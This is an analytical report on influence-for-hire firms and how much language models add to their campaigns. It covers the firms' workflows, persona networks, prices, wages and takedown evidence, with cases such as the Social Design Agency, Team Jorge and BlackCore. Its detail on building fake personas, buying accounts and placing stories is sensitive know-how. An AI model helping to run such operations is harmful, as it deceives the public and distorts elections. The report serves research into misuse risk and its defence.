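# Influence operations for hire and how much language models add to them

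## What does it mean for a language model to add something to a hired influence operation?

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to change what a target audience believes or does. The message may be true, since the deception usually concerns who is speaking or how many people really hold the view. Governments run such operations against other countries, and politicians run them against rivals at home. Besides persuasion, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) includes efforts to rouse people who already agree and to distract the public from an awkward story.

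Contractors do much of this work. An influence-for-hire firm is a private company that plans and runs influence operations for paying clients, often alongside ordinary marketing. In December 2019 Twitter suspended 88,000 accounts that had promoted the Saudi government's positions. Grossman and Ramali note that Twitter attributed the accounts to Smaat, a Saudi digital marketing firm, and not to the government. *Disinformation-for-hire*, a background piece from the Center for International Media Assistance (CIMA), gives a count, now several years old, of more than 65 such firms in 48 countries. In one of its cases, Bolivian officials hired a US communications firm in 2019, and the firm built fake accounts and fake fact-checking websites to support the interim president.

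Language models, the programs behind chatbots, write fluent text on request, and writing is one of the things that influence-for-hire firms sell. In January 2023, Goldstein and colleagues from OpenAI, Stanford and Georgetown forecast that propagandists-for-hire who automated their text might gain a competitive advantage, and that outsourced firms would matter more as a result. Their report grew out of a 2021 workshop with 30 experts. The size of the advantage depends on how much of a firm's work is writing.

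### From the client's order to the final report

The best-documented firm is the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Russian public relations company under US, British and EU sanctions. Its best-known campaign, Doppelgänger, began in 2022 and used copies of established news sites to weaken support for Ukraine. Lund University's *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (2025) assesses the firm using leaked documents, and journalists have since obtained more. The leaks concern several projects and together cover every stage of a campaign.

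The order comes from the Russian presidential administration. Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026), in *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West*, describe work chats in which a senior official there deals with funding and, at one point, waits for approval from someone higher up. Then comes a plan. A document from May 2023 proposes to deepen quarrels within Western elites and encourage anti-government protest, and recommends dropping openly pro-Russian messages. (Many of the files name no author, so the client may have written some of the plans itself.)

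The next stage is research. Euromaidan Press (2024) summarised a video, probably aimed at clients, in which the firm's head describes 24 staff who monitor more than 1,000 opinion leaders in six languages every day. An analytics department studies each audience and drafts talking points. After that, the creative team starts on cartoons, videos, comments, articles in the style of the local press, and at least 180 memes a month for Germany and France.

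The firm posts the material through personas, which are invented identities with a name, a picture and a history. Each persona appears on one or more fake accounts, meaning accounts that misrepresent who runs them. According to pdjukes, in *'Engineering Human Souls'*, the SDA files contain instructions for inventing citizens with suitable biographies and grievances, along with quotas for each country and platform. The firm must open or buy the accounts and replace any that a platform removes.

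DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes a feeder-and-amplifier system in which websites controlled by the operators host the articles, and Telegram networks and clusters of X accounts spread them. SDA also bought advertisements. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) estimates that those in the EU drew over 123,000 clicks and earned Meta at least about $338,000, all after the EU had sanctioned SDA.

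The last stage is measuring results and reporting them to the client. SDA logs what each account posted, on which platform and on what date. In the leak, the Ukrainian outlet Espreso found SDA statistics showing almost 34 million comments from January to April 2024, or about 280,000 a day. A later file on a false story that Armenia's prime minister had bought a villa in Marseille lists reactions in the local media and a claimed total of more than ten million views. The firm's targets are also counts. The plan that Khodorkovsky translated in *Projects 2026* sets a target of 50 publications a month for each of four sites posing as think tanks. All these figures count output or exposure, and a contractor supplies them to the client who pays it. None of them measures whether people changed their minds.

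### The firm, its suppliers and the state's own staff

SDA and its competitors get some of what they use from other suppliers. *The Influence-Cybercrime Nexus* (Ben-Am and Michlin-Shapir, 2026) describes the business as a market in layers. Clients set the goals. Below them, government departments and contractors such as SDA turn the goals into content and networks of accounts. The bottom layer consists of suppliers who rent out servers, register web domains, process payments or run SIM farms, which are racks of SIM cards that provide phone numbers in bulk. Sellers of ready-made accounts also belong in this layer, as do engagement sellers, who supply likes, views, followers or comments by the thousand.

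A supplier does not need to know or care what the campaign is about. Ben-Am and Michlin-Shapir argue that most of the criminal infrastructure makes its money from ordinary fraud and theft, and that influence operations are a marginal share of its business. The influence-for-hire firm, by contrast, takes the client's brief and is responsible for the result.

Governments that could do the work in-house may still outsource it for reasons that have little to do with the price of text. *In-House Vs. Outsourced Trolls* (DiResta, Grossman and Siegel, 2021) proposes two: governments can deny involvement if someone exposes the operation, and they get newer tactics than their own institutions commonly have.

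### Uplift over what?

Marginal uplift is what a language model adds to an operation's savings or effect, compared with a baseline of the best the same buyer could do without one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) criticises the inconsistent use of "uplift". Some organisations use it for any gain in human performance from AI, others use it only for help to bad actors, and OpenAI, when it uses the word at all, uses it for differences between model versions. The paper also objects that the word implies improvement. Marginal uplift can be zero, or negative if correcting bad drafts takes longer than writing good ones.

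Researchers in several fields of AI risk insist on a baseline. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first estimates the risk from attackers who get no benefit from AI, then estimates what AI adds. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) allows comparison with either older technology or other models. Comparison with other models matters whenever a company cuts off a customer. If the customer can switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without its maker watching, the company's model was adding only the difference between the two.

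*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) measures uplift as the ratio of a person's performance with the model to their performance without it, when they still have search engines and other common tools. A ratio of 1 means no gain. This baseline is sensible for someone working alone, but it leaves out the most important conventional tool for influence operations, a firm hired to run them. An experiment that compares students with and without a chatbot will therefore overstate what the chatbot adds for anyone who can pay such a firm.

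What a language model adds depends on the buyer. A state with trained staff can already write, translate and post, so the model mostly saves labour. It may also remove some risks. Goldstein and colleagues recount how Russian military intelligence ran a news site on Syria under the bylines of invented journalists, who began to plagiarise each other until an editor at another publication noticed. Operators linked to the Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll factory", later hired real freelancers, who grew suspicious and exposed the outlets they were writing for. A model that produces original articles in seconds removes the need to plagiarise or hire freelancers. This is a real gain for a capable state, although it improves the operation's cover rather than giving the state a new ability.

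A candidate for office may have no staff to run an influence operation but can hire a firm to do it. Cornelissen, Findlay and Scholtz (2026) call influence for hire a defining feature of African electoral politics, with coordinated networks of paid influencers manufacturing political sentiment at scale. In the Kenyan case that CIMA describes, firms recruited influencers and hourly workers and told them over WhatsApp which hashtags to push and when. The candidate can therefore already buy a working campaign without a language model. A model helps this buyer only if it lowers the firm's price or improves its work, and it does not supply the influencers' followers.

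Amateurs with no staff or money gain the most relative to what they could do before. Goldstein and colleagues give two early examples: a researcher who adapted a free model and put more than 30,000 of its posts on the message board 4chan, and a medical student who sent machine-written comments to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. Volunteers could not tell the student's comments from human ones. For someone who could do nothing before, Vaccaro and colleagues' ratio divides by zero and becomes infinite, which they treat as a flag for a new capability. That is a reasonable warning, but it does not measure the size of the gain, since the ratio is infinite whether the newcomer reaches ten people or ten million. Both men also used venues that accepted text from strangers, so they did not have to build or buy an audience first.

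### Cost shares

For savings, a simple sum keeps the claims honest. Call the part of the total budget that goes to one activity its cost share. Then:

total saving = sum, over all activities, of (cost share × fractional cut in that activity's cost)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm spends 20% of its budget on writing and a language model makes writing 75% cheaper. The firm's total costs fall by 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15, or 15%. The same budget now buys 1 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.18 times as much activity, or about 18% more. Even if writing became free, the firm would save only 20%.

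If the same firm keeps spending 20% of its budget on writing when the price falls to a quarter of what it was, it gets four times as much text, and could truthfully announce that it produces four times as many posts. But it has no more accounts to post from and no more advertising than before. Fourfold output and an 18% larger operation both correctly describe the effect of the same price drop, and public discussion tends to focus on the first.

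The same calculation applies to other activities. If the model also halved the cost of monitoring, and monitoring took 10% of the budget, the total saving would rise by five points to 20%. If someone has to check the model's drafts, the cost of checking reduces the saving on writing. The formula holds all other prices fixed, but they may rise if many firms expand at once and bid for the same accounts or advertising space. It also counts only money, so it leaves out any gain from posts that persuade better than the ones they replaced.

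### Posts, people and opinions

The cost of producing a post is easy to confuse with the cost of reaching a real person or changing an opinion. Goldstein and colleagues' calculation covers only the cost of producing a post, not whether anyone reads it. They compare paying people to write posts with paying people to review a model's drafts. When running the model costs almost nothing, using the model is cheaper if a person can find a usable draft in less time than it takes to write a post. If one draft in five is usable, the two methods cost the same when a person can review five drafts in the time it takes to write one post. They reasonably called this a moderate assumption.

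In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) give figures for all three steps, for a chatbot that argued openly for a policy. They point out that people must receive a message and then accept it to be persuaded, and that most research had tested only acceptance. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to talk to the chatbot, and 55 people did. Each conversation cost $3.68, of which about $0.05 was for running the model and the rest was for advertising. If one conversation in twenty produces a lasting change of view, as in their survey experiment, each persuaded voter cost $74. With a free model, the figure would have been about $73.

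Their comparison with ordinary campaigning is less reliable. They estimate that video advertisements cost $100 per persuaded voter, which makes the chatbot look cheaper. This estimate assumes that the videos keep only 1% of their survey effect in real life, the lowest guess among the 12 experts they asked, while the chatbot keeps all of its effect. At the experts' median guess of 14%, the videos would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. They also used chatbot models from 2024 and 2025. A more persuasive model would lower the cost of changing an opinion but not the cost of finding someone to talk to.

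Covert operations are harder to assess because the usual evidence is clicks and shares, which Goldstein and colleagues call inadequate proxies for influence. They cite Christopher Bail and colleagues, who compared Twitter users who had interacted with Internet Research Agency accounts in late 2017 with users who had not, and found no substantial effect on political attitudes. An operation that aims to distract people doesn't have to change their opinions, so the cost of reaching each person is a better guide.

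### What makes a good chokepoint

A chokepoint is an input that an operation needs and someone else can make scarce, expensive or slow to replace. A hired operation's possible chokepoints are its accounts, distribution, payments and access to models. How good a chokepoint each one is depends on the answers to four questions.

The effect of restricting an input depends on how many suppliers it has, how hard it is for the firm to replace, and how soon activity recovers. An input is easier to restrict when three companies control it than when hundreds of anonymous vendors sell it. The damage to Smaat from Twitter's suspension of 88,000 accounts in 2019 depended on the price of new accounts and on how long they took to become convincing. Ben-Am and Michlin-Shapir stress that an operator who loses one vendor can buy from another. They still want governments to go after the infrastructure, and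 they point to the Dutch authorities' seizure of 800 servers in May 2026, which disrupted Iranian espionage campaigns. These positions are consistent only if enforcement continues long enough to make the whole service scarce or expensive, so a useful measure of a seizure is how many weeks customers went without the service.

Goldstein and colleagues expected marketing firms to get access to language models whatever restrictions developers imposed, because such firms have legitimate uses for them. Some influence-for-hire firms present themselves as marketing agencies, and a rule strict enough to keep them all out would also keep out many real agencies.

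## Who sells influence operations, and what do they charge?

Prices range from the few thousand dollars that freelancers on Russian-language criminal forums charge for a smear campaign to the millions that firms ask for work on a presidential election. In an interview with Pédech (2026), in *Ingérences numériques étrangères*, Anne-Sophie Dhiver described a growing economy of intermediaries and private companies that sell online influence, but she did not estimate its size. Dhiver is deputy head of Viginum, the French government service that watches for foreign interference online.

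Few sellers publish their prices, and those who discuss them are usually trying to make a sale. Outsiders rely on brochures, undercover recordings, test purchases, leaks, takedown reports and government filings. These sources vary in reliability, so it makes little sense to average a price from a brochure with one from a receipt.

### What sellers ask for

Aglaya, an Indian surveillance company, offered a service called "Weaponized Information" in a brochure that the news site Motherboard published in 2016. The company promised to discredit a chosen target online for €2,500 a day, in campaigns of 8 to 12 weeks. A campaign would have cost €100,000 to €150,000 if the firm billed five days a week, or €140,000 to €210,000 if it also billed for weekends. The brochure offered hacking too. Aglaya's founder told Motherboard that the firm had written the brochure for one customer. The brochure shows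 what the firm was willing to offer and at what price, but it doesn't prove that the firm could do the work or that anybody paid.

A proposal to a named client is somewhat better evidence, because it describes a particular job. In 2016 Psy-Group, an Israeli private intelligence company, drew up plans for Donald Trump's presidential campaign. The New York Times reported in 2018 that one plan, priced at more than $3 million, would have used fake online personas to win over Republican convention delegates. The newspaper found no evidence that the campaign accepted the offer.

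Psy-Group did find a smaller customer the next year. Adam Entous and Ronan Farrow reported in The New Yorker in 2019 that the head of a company managing the public hospital in Tulare, California, paid the firm $230,000 to influence an election for one seat on the hospital's board. Anonymous websites attacked the challenger, who still won easily.

The best-known asking prices come from hidden recordings of Team Jorge, a group of Israeli contractors. According to OCCRP's *Hacks, Bots and Blackmail*, reporters posed in July and August 2022 as intermediaries for a client in Chad who wanted to delay an October election, perhaps indefinitely. They later identified the group's leader as Tal Hanan, who denied any wrongdoing. Andrzejewski (2023), in *Team Jorge*, described the investigation for Forbidden Stories, the journalists' consortium behind it. The group asked for between €6 million and €15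 million to interfere in an election. It claimed to have worked on 33 presidential-level campaigns and succeeded in 27.

The reporters could check some of the sales claims. Daily Maverick's *Hacks, bots and blackmail* (2023) reports that they verified the group's ability to get into the messaging accounts of important political targets and to run campaigns through fake accounts. In one test, they asked for a false rumour about the death of an internet-famous emu, and the group's accounts spread it. The 27 successes are harder to assess, because a contractor can count every election its client won, including those the client would have won anyway. A firm that worked mostly for presidents who rarely lose would have an impressive record even if its work had changed no votes.

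Team Jorge ran its fake accounts with software called Advanced Impact Media Solutions, or AIMS. Hanan said it controlled more than 30,000 personas. Some had accounts on several platforms, and a few had credit cards and Airbnb profiles to make them look like real people. The software could also draft short posts from a few keywords, in a positive or negative tone. All this was on sale before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the baseline for marginal uplift should include large numbers of fake personas and some automated writing.

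The recordings are weaker evidence of price, because Hanan was making an opening offer to a fictitious rich client in a negotiation that never finished.

### What a test purchase bought

Recorded Future's *The Price of Influence* describes two completed deals. In 2019 the US security company invented a business, which it called Tyrell Corporation, and hired two vendors from Russian-language criminal forums. It paid one, whom it nicknamed Raskolnikov, $1,850 to praise the business, and the other, Doctor Zhivago, $4,200 to attack it. Both vendors believed the customer was genuine, and both campaigns were running within a month.

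Raskolnikov opened accounts for the company on several social networks and gathered more than 100 followers for each, then placed two nearly identical articles, one on a minor site and the other in a newspaper almost a century old. The English was poor, and Recorded Future sent the articles back several times before they could pass for the work of a local journalist. Of everything in the purchase, this is where a current language model would most clearly have helped, by making those revisions unnecessary.

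Doctor Zhivago wrote better English and had a more elaborate method. The vendor's team published articles suggesting that the company mistreated its employees. Older accounts posted links to the articles, and newer accounts reposted them after befriending people in the target country. Doctor Zhivago said the team usually created a few thousand accounts for such a job because platforms would ban many of them. The vendor also offered to file a false police complaint linking the company to human trafficking, but Recorded Future did not accept the offer.

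Both vendors supplied lists of British and international outlets where they said they could place a story. Raskolnikov's list has 44 prices, from $180 for a site about car insurance to $49,440 for the Financial Times, with a median of $600. Doctor Zhivago's prices run from $100 to $18,385. Recorded Future did not spend enough to buy a story in the famous outlets, so its test does not show whether they would have accepted one from either vendor.

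For each of the six sites on both lists, Doctor Zhivago asked 2.2 to 2.6 times as much as Raskolnikov. One regional site cost $600 from Raskolnikov and $1,340 from Doctor Zhivago. Much of a placement fee may therefore go to the broker, and a customer could save more than half the fee by comparing brokers' prices, without any new technology.

A test purchase is the best evidence of what a small buyer pays and receives, but it shows little about whether the campaign persuaded anyone. Tyrell Corporation had no customers to lose and no staff to answer the accusations, and some of the followers may have been bots. Recorded Future did see comments that looked like questions from real people, and the planted stories came up in web searches. These results show that the vendors delivered the campaign, and they had promised nothing more measurable than that.

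### What platforms, leaks and filings add

Takedown reports come from the companies that host the fake accounts. In May 2019 Facebook removed 265 accounts, pages, groups and events that it linked to Archimedes Group, another Israeli firm, and banned the firm from its services. The network mostly targeted African countries, including Nigeria, Togo and Angola. About 2.8 million accounts followed at least one of its pages, and it had spent around $812,000 on Facebook ads since 2012.

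A platform can see logins and payments that outsiders can't, so it is well placed to show that one operator controls many accounts. Its follower counts can include other fake accounts as well as people. Archimedes paid the $812,000 to Facebook, and its clients could have paid Archimedes much more. Facebook did not name the clients.

Clients tend to become known through carelessness. Stanford's *Mind Farce*, a study of a later firm called Mind Force, reports that an employee's LinkedIn profile named the government of Angola as the client, which analysis of posting times would not have revealed.

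Leaked correspondence can record both the client and the price. Emails from Cambridge Analytica, the defunct British political consultancy, show that Hanan asked it for $160,000 in 2015 for eight weeks' work on a campaign in Latin America. In 2017 he offered to work in Kenya, and Cambridge Analytica replied that its clients would not pay $400,000 to $600,000 a month. These emails deserve more weight than the recordings because a consultancy in the same business knows the going rate better than a fictitious client from Chad, and Hanan asked it for far less than €6 million. But whoever leaks files chooses which ones to release, and internal files can contain the same inflated results that a contractor reports to its client. Both problems affect the Social Design Agency's files.

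The US Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political work for a foreign client to register, disclose their contracts and payments, and file copies of what they distribute. The filings are public on the Justice Department's website and carry legal penalties for lying, so they are good evidence of what declared persuasion costs and contains. One filing from June 2026 contains an emailed brief from FactSignal (2026) about anti-Zionism on the political left, with a request that readers forward it to family, neighbours and colleagues. Firms that work in secret do not register, so a firm's absence from the filings is not evidence that it does no such work.

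### What BlackCore offered

BlackCore is the best documented of the recent sellers, although nobody has established who owns it. Journalists obtained its documents, Viginum examined its servers, Meta compared its accounts, and university researchers matched an internal report against real Facebook pages.

BlackCore's web domain dates from August 2025. On its website and LinkedIn page, the company called itself "an elite influence, cyber, and technology company" and offered its services to governments and political campaigns, according to Stargardter and Satter (2026), in *France probes whether Israeli firm BlackCore interfered in local elections, sources say*. On a demonstration page that Viginum found, it claimed 1,600 personas across Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and offered bulk private messages and a way into existing online communities. Antipov (2026), in *Фейки, боты и «правильные»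 комментарии. BlackCore превратила информационные операции в B2B-сервис*, reports that the firm claimed to control several thousand fake accounts. The firm also promised to draw in real users and suppress rival messages. Its two figures for its size don't match, which is a reason to treat both as advertising.

Viginum also traced login pages for some of the tools. One tool generated data for personas. Another used a language model to turn a request into keywords, then automatically searched Facebook for matching groups. Calculations about the cost of writing leave out this use of a model to find an audience.

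BlackCore published no prices, and none of the documents that have come out gives one.

### The French municipal elections

In the weeks before France's municipal elections of 15 and 22 March 2026, websites and social media accounts attacked three candidates of the hard-left party La France Insoumise: Sébastien Delogu in Marseille, François Piquemal in Toulouse and David Guiraud in Roubaix. Viginum named the operation Rokh Solis and published a technical report on it in June. The English summary in the Social Science Research Council's *VIGINUM Technical Report* describes four sites with common technical features, backed by coordinated accounts on TikTok, Instagram, X and Facebook.

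The operators registered the four sites between 9 and 19 February. One posed as the blog of a former colleague of Delogu's and accused him of a serious crime. Someone put up flyers around Marseille with QR codes that led to it. A Facebook page impersonated a real child-protection charity, copying its posts for a week before beginning to accuse Piquemal. Viginum judged the accusations against the candidates to be plainly inaccurate or misleading. Stargardter and Satter add that hostile advertisements also appeared in Toulouse's local newspaper, La Dépêche du Midi, which said it would take legal action against the people behind them.

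In a separate part of the operation, the operators staged both sides of a quarrel, apparently hoping that real people would join in. One site claimed to help Muslim voters choose candidates and listed 108 from the left, most of them from La France Insoumise. Accounts using the name of a banned Islamist group praised the site, while an invented Catholic nationalist movement warned against it.

Few real people engaged with the campaign. Viginum counted 338 comments on the three main Facebook pages, from 138 accounts, 48 of which commented on at least two of the pages. Nine comments under one video arrived in the same minute. The fake blog's X account had 416 followers on 5 March, 403 of which had joined the platform the day before. Three days later it had 13, probably because X had suspended the rest. The false charity page had about 1,900 followers that looked inauthentic, and its posts about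 Piquemal drew no reactions. The operators also paid a press-release service to place an article about the Muslim voters' guide on well-known sites, including the Associated Press's, but Viginum found only five shares of the guide on social media.

One TikTok account in the name of the Catholic movement did have a large following, with 112,500 followers, but it had earlier posted anti-Muslim videos in English, apparently as an Irish news account. Its owner had changed the name and language and kept the followers. An audience may be of little use for a purpose other than the one it was collected for, particularly in local elections in a different country.

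The operators used generative AI throughout. Viginum found images made with Google's Gemini and artificial faces on the fake profiles. This cheaper content did not bring the operators readers, and they still made careless mistakes. Whoever set up one of the Facebook pages against Delogu misspelled his name in the page's address, its email account and its Instagram handle.

Dhiver told Pédech that none of the four foreign operations detected during the election campaign had spread beyond its own accounts and sites, and that they were unlikely to have distorted what citizens knew. The results fit that judgement but cannot prove it. Guiraud won, Delogu withdrew before the second round to avoid splitting the left-wing vote, and Piquemal lost narrowly and asked a court to annul the result. Viginum measured online visibility, so its low figures do not cover people who saw the flyers or the newspaper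 advertisements. Le Monde exposed the operation on 9 March, six days before the first round, and most of the central accounts soon disappeared, which left the operation less time to find an audience.

### Scotland, New York and Togo

Marc-Antoine Brillant, the head of Viginum, said in June that the same methods appeared to have been used in operations in Scotland, New York, Angola and Togo (L'Orient Today, *Israeli firm BlackCore suspected of meddling in New York and Scotland votes*, 2026). The evidence is much stronger for some of these places than for others.

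Between January and May 2026, Viginum counted about 1,400 comments from at least 256 fake accounts, or between five and six per account, mostly under posts by Scotland's First Minister John Swinney, his office and the Scottish National Party. The comments looked machine-written, and the party's head of digital told Reuters (in a report carried by L'Orient Today) of an "unprecedented level of negative reactions and comments" from apparent bots. Most of the time, the accounts promoted posts about lifestyle and cryptocurrency. They look like a pool of accounts that is occasionally used for political work, which would spread the cost of maintaining them over many customers.

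Little evidence ties the French network to New York. A few of its accounts joined local Facebook groups in October 2025, and two of them shared posts by Andrew Cuomo, who was then running for mayor and lost to Zohran Mamdani. The link to Togo rests on a TikTok account that praised an Israeli hospital project there, and on a connected user's order, placed on a freelancer marketplace, for AI-made videos for Togolese or Gabonese audiences. The same user had paid a freelancer for the logo of a fake Palestinian charity. Whoever ran these projects bought simple creative work piece by piece, as a small marketing agency would.

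### The training course in Angola

BlackCore seems to have sold training in Angola. *BlackCore’s Influence Operations for Hire* (2026), by the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group, describes a programme for government employees that included launching a supervised influence operation. The course began on 19 January 2026 and lasted more than 14 weeks, according to Antipov's summary of the findings. Trainees learned storytelling, copywriting, traffic management and social media work. They also ran real campaigns and then reviewed the results with their instructors.

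Much of the practical work involved Agita News, an invented news page on Facebook. Personas, some with probably AI-generated faces, shared its posts in Facebook groups. A spreadsheet called "FB Activity" listed each post's date and link, the page it came from, the groups to share it in next and the persona responsible. It named five personas, and the Citizen Lab confirmed with high confidence that two were fake. Viginum separately found 48 accounts with Portuguese-sounding names that promoted the Angolan government and its ruling party. Some had commented in French under official posts, presumably because an operator or a program had picked the wrong language.

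The reach figures are far higher than in France. One Agita News post got close to 200,000 views. Some deceptive posts collected around 20,000 reactions, and a few of these later approached 50,000. But BlackCore sold artificial reactions as well as content, so it may have generated an unknown share of these numbers itself. If no post got much more than 200,000 views, 50,000 reactions would mean that about a quarter of viewers responded, which is hard to believe for a new page.

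Even if much of its apparent audience was fake, Agita News probably reached more people than the French sites did. The Angolan trainees had 14 weeks, local groups to post in and, apparently, the government on their side. The French operation had about a month and was an outsider in another country's election. Both had access to AI-generated content, so that access cannot explain the difference.

### Who ran these operations, and who paid?

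The best evidence is the links between the accounts. Stargardter and Satter had seen undated documents in which BlackCore took credit for a 14-week operation on behalf of an African government. When asked, Meta told them that the network behind that operation was tied to the one in France, and that the activity originated in Israel. Viginum found the same connection through accounts that had changed their names and liked each other's posts. The Citizen Lab thinks Meta's August 2026 report on an Israeli network that mass-produced comments with AI is probably also about BlackCore.

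Linking the accounts to the company requires separate evidence. The African documents came from a person who insisted on secrecy and whose motives are unknown. Viginum found Hebrew characters in image files, accounts located in Israel, and an internet address that hosted both a BlackCore page and the amplification tools. One of the tools bore the name of Galacticos, a Tel Aviv company. Galacticos told Libération that one of the domains in question belonged to an unfinished, never-used product, and denied having owned or operated another. Viginum concluded that BlackCore was probably behind the French campaign, but said it could not determine the exact role of each related company because their ties were so tangled.

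BlackCore may be little more than a brand. Stargardter and Satter found no trace of it in Israel's company records and could not find out who ran it. The Citizen Lab could not identify BlackCore's staff or the Angolan trainees. It also could not directly confirm that the course took place, but rated it highly likely because the internal report matched accounts and pages that existed.

No public evidence identifies the client in France. Brillant spoke of "the sponsor or sponsors, if indeed they exist", which leaves open the possibility that the operators acted on their own. France asked Israel for an explanation, and the Israeli embassy replied that Israel had no intention of interfering in French politics. In May, Paris prosecutors began investigating whether a foreign state had targeted the three candidates, according to Stargardter (2026). So far the evidence points to a private company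 in Israel. Swinney's complaint about "hostile state online interference" in Scotland went beyond that evidence, since a firm can work from a country without working for its government.

### Prices asked and prices paid

The table separates asking prices from prices that a customer is known to have paid or agreed to pay. The prices for articles, comments and monthly social media marketing come from the two vendors' price lists in Recorded Future's test.

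| Service | Price asked | Price paid or agreed | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article written to order | $15 or $45 per 1,000 characters (2019) | No separate payment known | Text |
| Comment on a news story | $100 for ten (2019) | No separate payment known | A little text, plus accounts to post it from |
| Placed story | $100 to $49,440, depending on the outlet (2019) | Part of the $1,850 and $4,200 packages below | Mostly access |
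| Monthly campaign, small | $350 to $550 for social media marketing (2019) | $1,850 to praise a company, $4,200 to attack it (2019) | Text, accounts and placements |
| Monthly campaign, professional | Aglaya: €50,000 to €75,000. Team Jorge: about $80,000 (2015) to $600,000 (2017) | Psy-Group: $230,000 for a whole local campaign (2017) | Mostly access, research and staff |
| National election | Psy-Group: over $3 million (2016). Team Jorge: €6 million to €15 million (2022) | None confirmed | Access, hacking and intelligence, with some text |

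Outside buyers have given their own accounts of what they paid only for the small campaigns, as the gaps in the third column show. Every figure for a national election comes from a seller. Real fees for that work may be much lower than the quotes, as Hanan's offers to Cambridge Analytica suggest. The prices also come from different years and currencies, and most date from before ChatGPT.

Writing is cheap when sellers price it separately. At the menu rates, an article of 3,000 characters, or roughly 500 words, cost between $45 and $135. Raskolnikov's median price for getting a story onto a website was $600, or 4 to 13 times as much. The gap was wider for better-known outlets, which charged more for placement while the text cost the same to write. The $10 price of a comment mostly pays for an account that looks like a real person's, since the comment itself takes a few seconds to write.

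## What does an operation cost to run, and where does the money go?

In 2019 a forum vendor charged $10 for a comment. In 2022 a Russian troll factory offered its staff wages that work out at 7 to 11 cents per comment. At that rate, writing would have accounted for about 1% of the vendor's price. Operators have other costs, though, and some pay writers much more. The evidence on what they spend comes from job advertisements, US court papers and leaked files.

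### Wages and quotas

Almost all the documented wages are Russian. To model what propagandists could save, Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, collected three sets of wage figures and converted them to 2022 dollars per hour. The sources gave monthly or yearly sums, so Musser assumed how long people worked. The calculations use a short month of 160 hours (eight hours a day, five days a week) and a long month of 240 hours (ten hours a day, six days a week).

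In 2014 and 2015 the Internet Research Agency advertised jobs for "social media specialists" and "content managers" at 40,000 rubles a month. That is $9.53 an hour with the shorter working month and the ruble at its strongest, or $2.86 with the longer month and the ruble at its weakest. Both figures use the same ruble wage, so the range doesn't reflect differences in pay between writers. Most of it comes from the ruble's fall in late 2014.

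A second estimate starts from the agency's reported 2014 budget of $10 million, half of it set aside for cash payments. The agency had 600 employees. If all the cash went on wages, the average employee earned $5 million ÷ 600 ÷ 12, or about $694 a month. Adjusted for inflation, that is $3.62 to $5.44 an hour. Musser notes that writers may have earned less, since the average includes other staff.

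Cyber Front Z, which appears to have links to the Internet Research Agency, offered the lowest wages. In 2022 a reporter from Fontanka, a St Petersburg news outlet, applied for a job there and got an offer. The pay was $1.41 to $2.78 an hour, or roughly $340 to $445 a month.

Cyber Front Z expected 200 comments a shift, which is 20 to 25 an hour. The Internet Research Agency expected staff who ran Twitter accounts to tweet only 5 to 6.25 times an hour. Musser puts all the wages and quotas into one pool and gets a cost per post of between $0.06 and $1.91, with an expected value of $0.44. But the pool mixes two different jobs. If each organisation's wages go with its own quota, the results are far apart:

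| Organisation | Hourly pay (2022 dollars) | Required output per hour | Labour cost per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Research Agency, 2014–15 | $2.86 to $9.53 | 5 to 6.25 tweets | $0.57 to $1.52 |
| Cyber Front Z, 2022 | $1.41 to $2.78 | 20 to 25 comments | $0.07 to $0.11 |

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's 2018 *Indictment* of the agency, the "specialists" who tweeted also created accounts that looked American and worked day and night shifts to match US time zones. The agency gave them lists of US holidays so that their accounts would post something suitable. Some of the cost of each tweet therefore went to maintaining a persona, and a program that only drafted tweets would not have saved that money.

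Quotas are also only what managers demanded. Staff who fell short cost more per post than the figure in the table, and a quota overstates how much people wrote if they pasted the same comment 50 times.

Musser's average of $0.44 is close to the best-known figure for China, where people call pro-government commenters the "50 cent army" because they supposedly earn about that much per post. The match is probably a coincidence. Musser cites research that casts doubt on the figure and suggests that most of these commenters are salaried officials who post as part of their job. That research does not estimate the government's cost per post, so the 50 cents is not a reliable price. Musser also warns that pay probably varies a good deal between regions, which makes the Russian figures a poor guide to what a firm in Nairobi or Manila pays.

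### The Internet Research Agency's accounts

The most detailed spending records come from the criminal case against Elena Khusyaynova, the accountant for Project Lakhta, a group of companies that included the Internet Research Agency. According to *Criminal Complaint* (Holt, 2018), an FBI agent's sworn statement, most of the project's money came from Concord, a business controlled by the Russian oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin, and Khusyaynova sent Concord an itemised budget about once a month.

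Project Lakhta spent about 720 million rubles ($12 million) in 2016 and 733 million ($12.2 million) in 2017. Its planned monthly budget rose from 60 million rubles for February 2017 to more than 114 million for June 2018. The yearly totals are better evidence than the planned budgets because they record actual spending. The requests Holt lists for May 2018, for example, add up to about 71 million of the 111 million rubles planned.

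According to the indictment, Project Lakhta had a monthly budget of more than 73 million rubles, or over $1.25 million, in September 2016. This covered work aimed at audiences in Russia, Ukraine and the European Union as well as interference in the US election. Meduza (2018), a Russian news outlet, cited records of about 500 staff at the agency, and the indictment lists just over 80 of them, or about a sixth, as working on the American project in July 2016. If spending was proportional to staff, the American project cost roughly $200,000 a month.

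Advertising took very little of the money. Between January and June 2018, Khusyaynova's budgets included 3.7 million rubles for Facebook advertisements and 385,000 for Instagram, together about 0.6% of a planned total of more than 650 million. Even if all those advertisements belonged to the American project, and the project still had a sixth of the budget, they would have been only about 4% of its costs. Another 1.1 million rubles went to bloggers and to "developing accounts" on Twitter.

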